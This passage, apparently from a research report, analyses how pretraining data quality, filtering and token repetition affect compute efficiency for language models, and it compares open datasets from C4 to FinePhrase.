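A large developer doesn't need to limit a fine-tuning set to a thousand examples to save compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on all of OpenThoughts3, with about 11,600 tokens per example and five passes, takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 1% of the compute needed to pretrain the same model on 10 trillion tokens.

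### Labour and faster experiments

Small curated sets most clearly save human work. Zhou and colleagues say that writing varied prompts and good answers is laborious and hard to scale. If an expert needs an hour for each solution, 1,000 solutions take about half a working year and 100,000 take about 50 working years. Small sets therefore make it possible to fine-tune models on subjects where only a few people can write good examples.

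This saving shrinks when a model can write the solutions. Guha and colleagues spent about $300, or roughly a cent per question, generating R1's answers to 31,600 questions. Sometimes even expert checking adds little. They used R1 to classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. The smaller model reached 81.9% accuracy when they kept only the answers that agreed with R1's majority verdict, and 82.8% when they kept only those that matched expert labels. R1 itself scored 73.9%.

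Small sets also let researchers test more ideas. On 16 H100 chips, the fine-tuning in *s1* took 26 minutes, while training on all 59,000 examples would take about a day. Guha and colleagues compared recipes on sets of 31,600 examples, and the recipe they chose kept improving models when they made the sets about ten times larger. At the scale of *s1*, testing a model can take more GPU time than training it. One full evaluation of Guha and colleagues' final model took 32 GPU-hours, more than four times the 7 GPU-hours of fine-tuning in *s1*.

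## Do data gains shrink as training runs grow?

Most of the multipliers so far come from runs that used only a small part of the available text. Strict filters work well in such runs because plenty of good text is left. A larger run can use up the filtered text and then have to repeat it, and a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the filtering of 245 billion web pages, treats every filtering decision as a trade-off between quality and the number of tokens. For DCLM-Baseline, filtering left 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion.

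### What a repeated token is worth

The usual formula comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, whose researchers trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on subsets of C4. They replaced the number of tokens in the scaling law with an effective number:

D′ = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−R/k))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and k is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so repeats are almost as good as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches about 16 × U, so no amount of repetition makes the text worth more than about 16 times its original size.

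| Passes | Equivalent passes of new text | Average value of a token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |

At a fixed model size, the last column also shows how much compute is lost. A run that makes 16 passes over the same text does only as well as a run on new text with 66% of the compute.

The common rule that up to about four passes through the same data do little harm comes from this formula. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass through 178 billion tokens.

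Too much repetition can also make a model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. Researchers call this overfitting. The formula can't represent it, since D′ never falls. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token as new and add a penalty to the loss:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + P × R × N/U

P is a constant that depends on the training settings. The penalty grows with the size of the model, N, so a larger model can make fewer passes through the same text. For 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes as the best choice. A fuller version of the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the model trained that way had a loss about 0.09 lower.

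Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly. For each repeated run, they found how much new text would have given the same model the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. This comes to about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 passes, so it may be much too optimistic about heavy repetition. However, the models behind the new estimate had at most 361 million parameters.

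In separate tests with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. A developer whose models grow faster than the supply of good text should therefore expect to repeat that text fewer times.

Better training settings can reduce the harm. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, though it made single-pass runs slightly worse. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained models to predict text with some of the input hidden, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as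 much text.

### When does DCLM-Baseline run out?

If a model trains on r tokens per parameter, it has D/r parameters, so the 6ND rule becomes

C = 6 × D²/r

Four passes through DCLM-Baseline supply 15.2 trillion tokens. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 760 billion parameters, which takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers often train smaller models on far more tokens, because small models take less compute to run. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, based on DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, the same 15.2 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with only 25 billion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

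Both limits are well below the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues give as an estimate for frontier pretraining. A run of that size would need many passes through DCLM-Baseline. It would need fewer through the text left by RefinedWeb's looser rules, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* puts at 24 trillion tokens:

| Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed | Passes through DCLM-Baseline | Passes through RefinedWeb text |
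|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 trillion | 11 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 224 trillion | 59 | 9 |

Suppose each token of DCLM-Baseline is worth two tokens of RefinedWeb text when both are new, which is about what the classifier saved in small runs. Under the 2023 formula, 11 passes through DCLM-Baseline are worth 62 trillion new RefinedWeb tokens, while 1.7 passes through the RefinedWeb text are worth 40 trillion, so the advantage shrinks from 2 to 1.5. At 600 tokens per parameter, DCLM-Baseline is worth 119 trillion and the RefinedWeb text 177 trillion. The multiplier is then about 0.7, which means the stricter filter does harm.

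These results depend on the assumed value of 2. With a value of 3, the multipliers would be 2.3 and 1.0. The results also depend on the formula for repeated tokens. If Chai and Xiong's estimate holds for very large models, the multiplier of 1.5 falls to at most 1.1.

Duplicates make the shortage worse. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the documents in one version of DCLM-Baseline were near-copies. In a version made from 20 times as much of Common Crawl, the share was 83%. If the share is similar in the full dataset, it has only about 650 billion tokens of distinct text, and the model sees each distinct document about six times on average in a single pass.

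Developers can increase the supply of text with other sources and synthetic data. But if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as much text.

### Matching the filter to the budget

A developer can also loosen the filter as the run grows. The best-known case for this comes from *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), which studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a common filter kept the 10% that an existing model rated as the best matches.

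When training covered 128 million examples, including repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

Goyal and colleagues then divided the data into tenths by quality and measured how quickly each tenth became less useful with repetition. After four passes, another pass through the best tenth helped less than a first pass through the fourth-best. ImageNet accuracy was highest when they kept the best 10% of the data for runs of up to 100 million examples, 20% for up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that. The exact numbers may not apply to language models, because CLIP compares each image with many captions, so it can learn more from repeated examples.

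For language models, Fang and colleagues found that a strict filter could still win after ten passes. They compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb text, from which DCLM's classifier selects the best 10%. Models trained for ten passes through the smaller dataset beat models trained for one pass through the larger one, with the same total number of tokens. This held over several orders of magnitude of compute, but only when they increased the weight decay. Their largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens:

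| Passes through DCLM-Baseline text | CORE score, usual weight decay | CORE score, best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Ten passes lowered scores by 6.1 points with the usual setting and by 2.7 with the best one. If scores rise by 8.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, as in DCLM's smaller runs, these losses are equivalent to cutting compute by factors of about 5 and 2. A team that kept the usual setting could wrongly blame the filter for much of the loss.

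The result doesn't show that ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset are always better, because the RefinedWeb text in this comparison wasn't repeated at all. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating the larger dataset a couple of times would beat repeating the smaller one many times. They also suggest repeating individual documents according to their quality, so that developers don't have to choose a single cutoff for all documents.

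Strict filters may lose some of their advantage even without repetition. In the Apple study that introduced BETR, the classifier built from benchmark questions, researchers tried keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a pool. The best share was 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 10% at 10²², and they projected 30% at 10²³. They summarise the trend as

best share in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

so the best share rises about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Their explanation is that larger models can learn from text that is noisier but more varied.

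If the formula held at larger scales, it would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and filtering would be useless in today's largest runs. But the formula is based on models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the researchers warn that a different curve might fit better near 100%. Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar tests with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They think the disagreement probably comes from the Apple study's extrapolation.

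A fixed filter can still help even as the best share of text to keep rises. At the larger scale of 6 × 10²² FLOP, the Apple researchers' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3 on ten benchmarks when trained on RefinedWeb text, 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline and 66.5 with BETR's selection. Filtering by classifier was therefore still clearly worthwhile at this scale when each dataset had enough text to train the model without repetition.

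### When no filter was best

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss any model could reach with any amount of compute. Common Crawl was far too large to train on in full, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples, often for many passes, and tuned the weight decay and training length. Their main measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia.

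They compared the 670-million-token sample with five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words ("the", "of" and so on) | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated passages | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English pages only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change this. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions if they trained long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. As the compute budget rose, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best, and its lowest loss came with a 1-billion-parameter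 model.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline looks unfair, since 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

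Mohri and colleagues also tested how much junk a model can tolerate. Web pages with shuffled words harmed a very small model but helped a larger one. For a harder test, they invented 10,000 words by choosing letters at random and strung them into documents that contained nothing to learn. These documents harmed small models, but the gap to the clean sample narrowed as models grew. Large models seem to learn to recognise such text and keep it separate from the rest.

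This only works if the model can identify the kind of text it is processing. When the researchers measured loss on only the first token of each document, adding shuffled pages no longer helped, because the model had no earlier words to identify them by. A page that looks reliable but contains false claims could do more lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four MMLU subjects and used a language model to judge them. On average, 2 to 6 pages per question supported the correct answer and at most 0.23 contradicted it, so errors of this kind were fairly rare in those subjects.

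### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Unfiltered text had a harder time outperforming the RefinedWeb version as samples grew. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it moved ahead after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it did better on the smallest sample but never on the largest, so the model has to grow along with the sample for unfiltered text to move ahead.

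Mohri and colleagues extended these measurements to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, once with the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 600 and once with the number of passes fixed at four. Both methods gave a crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for current frontier runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

The two methods give the same compute, 10³⁰ FLOP, but for very different runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and training would take 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters and fewer than six tokens per parameter. Both runs are far from current practice.

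The two methods' agreement also makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because both extrapolate from the same small experiments. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. The 1-billion-parameter model that crossed over after ten passes through 10 billion tokens used about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the prediction extends over more than a billionfold increase in compute. A small error in the fitted slope could move the predicted crossover by several orders of magnitude. The fits' being very close to straight lines shows only that the trend was regular over the range tested.

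The estimate also applies only to RefinedWeb's rules. Mohri and colleagues didn't estimate when unfiltered text would overtake DCLM-Baseline on the full pool, or whether it would ever beat a filter they hadn't tried. Their samples contained few duplicates, whereas the full Common Crawl has many.

Developers can also repeat the best pages more often than the rest, or save them for mid-training, and both options are better than repeating one filtered dataset or training on everything equally. The study did neither, and it used no synthetic data. Mohri and colleagues think synthetic text would probably raise the compute at which unfiltered text beats filtered text, because it adds to the supply of good tokens. If junk helps mainly by preventing overfitting, synthetic text might be better than junk at any scale. They also say filtering should remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck.

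A multiplier measures how much compute is needed to reach a given result, whereas this study measured the best result achievable from a limited pool of data. Filtering can save compute at every budget available to a developer and still lower the best result possible with unlimited compute.

### Why small tests can still rank datasets correctly

In DCLM, however, Li and colleagues found that ten datasets ranked in much the same order when used to train small models as when used to train larger ones. We would expect the rankings to change more if strict filters quickly lost their value as models grew.

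But DCLM's pool grows along with the model:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens in the pool | Pool tokens per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 57 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 57 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 57 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 57 |

DCLM had 57 pool tokens for every training token, so a filter could discard 98% of the pool and still leave enough for one pass. The larger models therefore needed no more repetition than the smaller ones. In the runs where unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb with a 1-billion-parameter model, Mohri and colleagues had at most about one pool token per training token, and sometimes only a tenth of one. DCLM's tests therefore show which text is best when it is plentiful, but not what happens when it runs out, as it did in those runs.

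The stable rankings are also weak evidence about the size of the gains, because two datasets can keep their order while the gap between them narrows. The models in this comparison used at most 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a frontier run.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls between the two sets of experiments. DCLM's full pool would hold about six times as many tokens as the run needs at the compute-optimal ratio, and about as many as it needs at 600 tokens per parameter. Keeping only the top 2% of the pool would mean repeating data, which would probably erase much of the benefit of the stricter filter. Looser filtering rules like RefinedWeb's should still save compute at this size if the crossing point is anywhere near 10³⁰ FLOP.

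Small experiments can better test whether data gains shrink with scale if they repeat data as often as the large run does. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small, high-quality set of Wikipedia articles with FineWeb to find the best proportions. A run of T tokens that draws a share h of them from a set of n tokens passes through that set T × h/n times. At the same share, a test run with a sixteenth of the tokens therefore repeats the Wikipedia articles a sixteenth as often, which makes a large share of them look harmless. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, such a test misjudged the best share of web text by 85 percentage points.

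The researchers corrected this by also shrinking the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth of its size, which kept the number of passes the same. The error fell to 10 points. With medical abstracts, the same approach reduced the error from 70 points to 15. It was less reliable for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, where it made a single short test worse.

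## How fast have open pretraining datasets improved?

Since 2019, researchers have released pretraining datasets that anyone can download. These datasets are the best public record of what data research has achieved, because an outsider can train the same model on an old dataset and a new one and compare the results.

The table lists the main releases. The CORE scores come from Li and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, except where the table gives another number. The ten-test averages come from Su and colleagues, the nine-test averages from Wang and colleagues, and the twelve-test averages from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. Scores from different sets of tests are not comparable.

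| Dataset | Year | Tokens | What was new | Best controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | 9 billion | Pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted | None with a predecessor |
| C4 | 2019 | 160 billion | Simple rules applied to a whole web crawl | CORE: 34.2 |
| The Pile | 2020 | 300 billion | Papers, code and legal opinions added to web text | Below OpenWebText in Patel and Han's test |
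| RedPajama | 2023 | 1.2 trillion | Web pages resembling Wikipedia, plus books, code and papers | CORE: 35.3 (C4: 34.2) |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 600 billion | Web text alone, with better extraction and deduplication | CORE: 36.9 (RedPajama: 35.3) |
| Dolma | 2023 | 3 trillion | More text than any earlier open dataset | CORE: 35.0 (RefinedWeb: 36.9) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 1.3 trillion | A classifier for educational pages | MMLU: 37 (FineWeb: 33) |
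| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | A classifier trained on instructions and explanations | CORE: 44.1 (FineWeb-Edu: 41.9 with twice the tokens) |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | 6.3 trillion | Several classifiers combined, plus rephrased text | Ten tests: 57.8, or 60.1 for the best part (DCLM: 57.0) |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 2025 | 1.1 trillion | Short training runs to choose the classifier's examples | Nine tests: 45.9 (FineWeb-Edu: 44.6) |
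| Dolma 3 Mix | 2025 | 5.9 trillion | More mathematics and code, and text from PDFs | Finished models only |
| FinePhrase | 2026 | 486 billion | Pages rewritten as tables, tutorials, FAQs and mathematics problems | Twelve tests: 17.2 (DCLM: 13.8) |

Some releases have aims other than a higher score. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed, so that developers can avoid legal trouble.

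### Slow progress until 2023

In Li and colleagues' test, CORE scores rose by only 2.7 points from C4 to RefinedWeb. At their rate of 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to using about 2.1× as much compute. Spread over the four years between the datasets, this is 1.2× a year. Dolma came out two months after RefinedWeb but scored lower.

C4 remained competitive for a long time. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues found that it still did better on HellaSwag than an unfinished version of FineWeb, and they closed the gap by adopting C4's filtering rules.

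Text extraction may explain much of the slow progress. C4, RedPajama and Dolma used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, while RefinedWeb's developers extracted text from the HTML themselves. Better extraction gives a multiplier of 2.5 to 2.8, which is larger than the whole gain from C4 to RefinedWeb.

The amount of text grew much faster. C4 has 160 billion tokens and FineWeb has 15 trillion, nearly 100 times as many. A test with 140 billion tokens doesn't measure this difference, but a large run benefits greatly from it. By the 2023 formula for repeated text, C4 is worth at most about 2.6 trillion new tokens, however many passes a model makes. A run on 2.6 trillion tokens of FineWeb would therefore match a run on 15 trillion tokens of C4, a multiplier of almost 6, even if FineWeb's text were no better.

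### The jump in 2024

Quality classifiers brought a much larger gain in 2024, though its size is uncertain. The CORE score rose from 36.9 with RefinedWeb to 44.1 with DCLM-Baseline, a multiplier of 6.9. But Li and colleagues also report a score of only 41.0 for a model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, with text chosen by the same classifier, which would make the multiplier 3.0. They deduplicated DCLM-Baseline differently but found that this changed scores by at most 0.2 points, so the training settings or some other difference probably explains most of the gap between 41.0 and 44.1.

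The comparison between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu is cleaner and allows a better estimate than "more than 2". FineWeb-Edu's CORE score rose from 38.7 with 140 billion tokens to 41.9 with 280 billion, or 3.2 points for a doubling. At that rate, FineWeb-Edu would need about 450 billion tokens to match the 44.1 that DCLM-Baseline scored with 140 billion, a multiplier of 3.2. The same calculation gives multipliers of 2.1 on MMLU and 2.3 on the full set of 53 tasks.

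Different teams released FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline in the same year, and the gap between the two datasets was at least as large as the gain from C4 to RefinedWeb over four years.

### Why the steps can't simply be multiplied

Su and colleagues measured one more step, a gain of 3.1 points from DCLM-Baseline to the best part of Nemotron-CC. They don't convert this gain into compute. If scores rise by 5 to 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the gain is equivalent to using 2.0 to 4.2 times as much compute.

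| Step | Gain in points | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) to RefinedWeb (2023) | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| RefinedWeb (2023) to DCLM-Baseline (2024) | 4.1 to 7.2 | 3.0 to 6.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) to the best part of Nemotron-CC (2024) | 3.1 | 2.0 to 4.2 |

Multiplying these steps gives a total of 13× to 59×, or 1.7× to 2.3× a year over five years. Patel and Han tested old and new datasets in one series of small runs and found 1.51× a year. The two estimates cover different datasets, and the multiplied estimate is also less reliable for several reasons.

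The first two steps use the 22 CORE tasks, while the third uses ten tasks that only partly overlap with those. Two of the ten, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, account for more than half of Nemotron-CC's gain. A different set of tests can reverse the order of the datasets. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared eight existing datasets by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. DCLM scored highest at 13.8, ahead of two newer datasets, Nemotron-CC's synthetic text (13.5) and Ultra-FineWeb (13.0).

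Which dataset scores higher also depends on the training budget. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens of training, but after 380 billion tokens, FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and two other tests.

A filter's gain also depends on the text it starts from. Wang and colleagues' classifier added 3.6 points when they applied it to FineWeb, but only 1.7 with text from DCLM, which was already better.

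Finally, teams usually publish a dataset when it beats its predecessors, often on tests they used during development. The gain measured at each step is therefore probably somewhat too large, and multiplying the gains compounds the error. If each of three gains is 30% too high, their product is about 2.2 times the true value.

Some gains between datasets are almost impossible to convert into a compute multiplier. FinePhrase leads DCLM by 3.4 points on twelve tests. Training larger models on one of FinePhrase's formats, with the number of tokens fixed, raised the score by 4.7 points from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters, but by only 1.5 points from 1.2 to 6.2 billion. The first rate gives FinePhrase a compute multiplier of about 6, and the second gives about 38.

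Testing several generations of data together is better than chaining separate comparisons. *CuraWeb* (2026) introduces a new dataset and compares it with DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and Dolma 3. The researchers train a new 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of each, with identical settings, then extend the two best runs to a trillion tokens. The longer runs can show whether the gap between the best two narrows.

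### Better filters or more text?

A new dataset usually differs from the last one in both its filter and the text to which its developers applied it. Li and colleagues' results for 1.4-billion-parameter models help to separate these:

| Training text | CORE score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, as released | 25.1 |
| Li and colleagues' own version of RefinedWeb | 27.5 |
| The same, filtered by the classifier | 30.2 |
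| DCLM-Baseline, as released | 31.1 |

The classifier accounted for 2.7 of the 6.0 points. Rebuilding RefinedWeb with a similar recipe added nearly as much, perhaps because of differences in extraction, deduplication or the choice of crawls.

Su and colleagues' results suggest that the underlying text can matter even more. They applied FineWeb-Edu's classifier to their own text from 13 crawls and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pages it selected. That model averaged 58.6 on their ten tests, while a model trained on the released FineWeb-Edu averaged 53.2. The classifier was the same, so it can't explain the gap, but the rest of the training mixture may also have differed because the runs belong to separate experiments.

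*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by applying DCLM's classifier to FineWeb and keeping about 1.5 trillion tokens. The paper's own selection method also starts from FineWeb, so the comparison between the two methods is fair.

Nemotron-CC shows that better methods can yield either better text or more of it. A model trained on the full dataset scored about as well on MMLU as one trained on DCLM (53.0 against 53.4). But Su and colleagues estimate that the dataset has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of real text, compared with about 1 trillion for DCLM and 0.2 trillion for FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, which has 1.1 trillion tokens, scored 59.0.

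Much of the extra text consists of good pages that earlier pipelines had thrown away. Su and colleagues changed the extraction program and dropped the simple rules, which gave them 57% more tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. They found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers agreed on only 10% of the pages that at least one accepted. Combining classifiers let them label 25% of the text as high-quality, compared with 11% for DCLM's classifier alone, and the model's average score was slightly higher.

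Extra text of the same quality has no measurable effect in a short training run but helps in a long one. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion came from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. The two models' averages over all ten tests were almost equal, at 64.7 and 64.2.

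Some recent releases mainly add a new source of text. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) contains 3 trillion tokens from PDFs. Its developers turned to PDFs because they had almost exhausted Common Crawl's HTML pages while making the FineWeb datasets.

### Are the steps getting smaller?

Gains from better filters of general English web text are probably shrinking. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier in three rounds, using each version to find examples for the next. The average scores were 44.8, 45.9 and 45.7, so the third round brought no gain. Keeping only pages that several classifiers accepted raised the score to 46.3, but a stricter filter leaves less text.

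Ai2's models show the same pattern at a larger scale. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes the mixture behind OLMo 2 as 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web. For the next generation, Ai2 used Dolma 3 Mix, with more mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives results for both generations at 32 billion parameters:

| Type of test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
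|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Mostly written answers | 79.1 | 79.8 |

The general scores hardly changed, while the code score nearly doubled. The two generations have similar architectures and training settings, so the data probably explain most of the difference, although the comparison also includes new mid-training data.

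Other specialised datasets have brought large gains. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Mahabadi et al., 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.8 to 12.6 points higher on the MATH benchmark when trained with its 133 billion tokens of mathematical web text than with strong alternatives.

FinePhrase is the main evidence that large general gains are still possible. It clearly beat DCLM, which had scored higher than every other existing dataset on the same twelve tests. But much of the lead may come from one reading test, SQuAD. In one experiment, FinePhrase's table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD. If the twelve tests count equally, this adds 1.6 points to the average, nearly half the lead. The same format did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag. The researchers warn that some of the gain may come from text that resembles the benchmarks' format.

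### What the datasets took to make

Few projects report how much research went into a dataset, but their papers contain enough to make rough estimates:

| Dataset | Authors | Experiments | H100 hours for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 8 | Over 70 models | 80,000 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59 | 416 | 80,000 to 160,000 (estimate) |
| Nemotron-CC | 9 | 18 models in the main results | 560,000 (estimate) |
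| Ultra-FineWeb | 12 | 20 models in the main results, plus short tests | Over 24,000 (estimate) |
| FinePhrase | 12 | 90 | 111,000 |

Li and colleagues give the time for one DCLM run at each size, from 26 hours for the smallest model to 7,300 for the longest standard run. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs in their main results together took about 66,000 hours. The total for all runs would be nearly 80,000 hours if the other 400 or so were all of the smallest size, and about 160,000 if they were all of the next size up.

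The estimate for Nemotron-CC covers 18 runs of a trillion tokens each, calculated at the speed of DCLM's runs. It leaves out the final run of 15 trillion tokens, which would add about 470,000 hours. The estimate for Ultra-FineWeb counts 1,200 hours for each full run and leaves out the short tests.

For FinePhrase, Hugging Face reports 12.7 GPU-years of experiments, which is about 111,000 hours. Generating the final dataset took only 14,700.

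These figures show no simple relation between effort and results. Su and colleagues used roughly seven times as much compute as Penedo and colleagues, mostly because they tested larger models for longer. That made their comparisons more relevant to real training runs, but didn't necessarily produce more ideas per hour of compute. The number of authors is also a poor measure of labour, since some may have worked for years and others for a few days.

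Later projects also build on earlier ones. Li and colleagues adopted RefinedWeb's rules. Su and colleagues used DCLM's classifier and trained their own classifiers on the 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues had sampled. Ultra-FineWeb and FinePhrase both start from FineWeb. The 24,000 hours for Ultra-FineWeb therefore leave out most of the research that made it possible.

### What the public record misses

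Frontier developers rarely publish their training data. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets and note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers. Even companies that let anyone download their models, such as Meta and Mistral, usually keep the datasets private. Nvidia is an exception, having released 6.6 trillion tokens that it used to train its Nemotron Nano 2 models (NVIDIA, 2025).

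The public datasets could overstate progress at the frontier, because some of their gains came from catching up with private methods. OpenAI used a quality classifier and MinHash deduplication for GPT-3 in 2020, while RefinedWeb still had no quality classifier in 2023. But OpenAI's classifier was probably not very good. In Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on similar examples did much worse than their own and brought little gain over the released RefinedWeb. So the public gain in 2024 seems to have been mostly new, at least compared with what OpenAI had in 2020. The methods frontier developers were using by 2023 are unknown.

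The public datasets could also understate progress, because private developers can afford much more synthetic text and can buy material they aren't allowed to share. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that DatologyAI prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens for Arcee's largest model and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models as a whole, compared with 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC.

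Comparing finished models doesn't show how much better private data is than open data. *Olmo 3* reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, trained on private data, beat Olmo 3 32B by 8.6 points on code and 7.7 on multiple-choice science, but scored 11.3 points lower on the tests that mostly need written answers. Alibaba's data may be better for code and science, but the two models also differ in training methods and in the amount of text they were trained on.

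## Have data or model improvements saved more compute?

The best-known estimate of efficiency progress, Ho and colleagues' figure of nearly 3× a year, doesn't separate data from models. In their version of the scaling law, a model trained in year Y behaves as if it had read more tokens than it really did:

effective tokens = D × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year and g is a growth rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from published test results. Parameters have a similar formula with their own growth rate. If newer models need fewer tokens, g is higher, whether developers chose better text or the models learned more from the same text. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate these two causes.

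Most of the efficiency gain they found was ambiguous in this way. They compared a 2012 recurrent network with GPT-3 and attributed 16.8% of the improvement to more efficient use of data and 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters. The rest came from larger models and more text.

### The case for data

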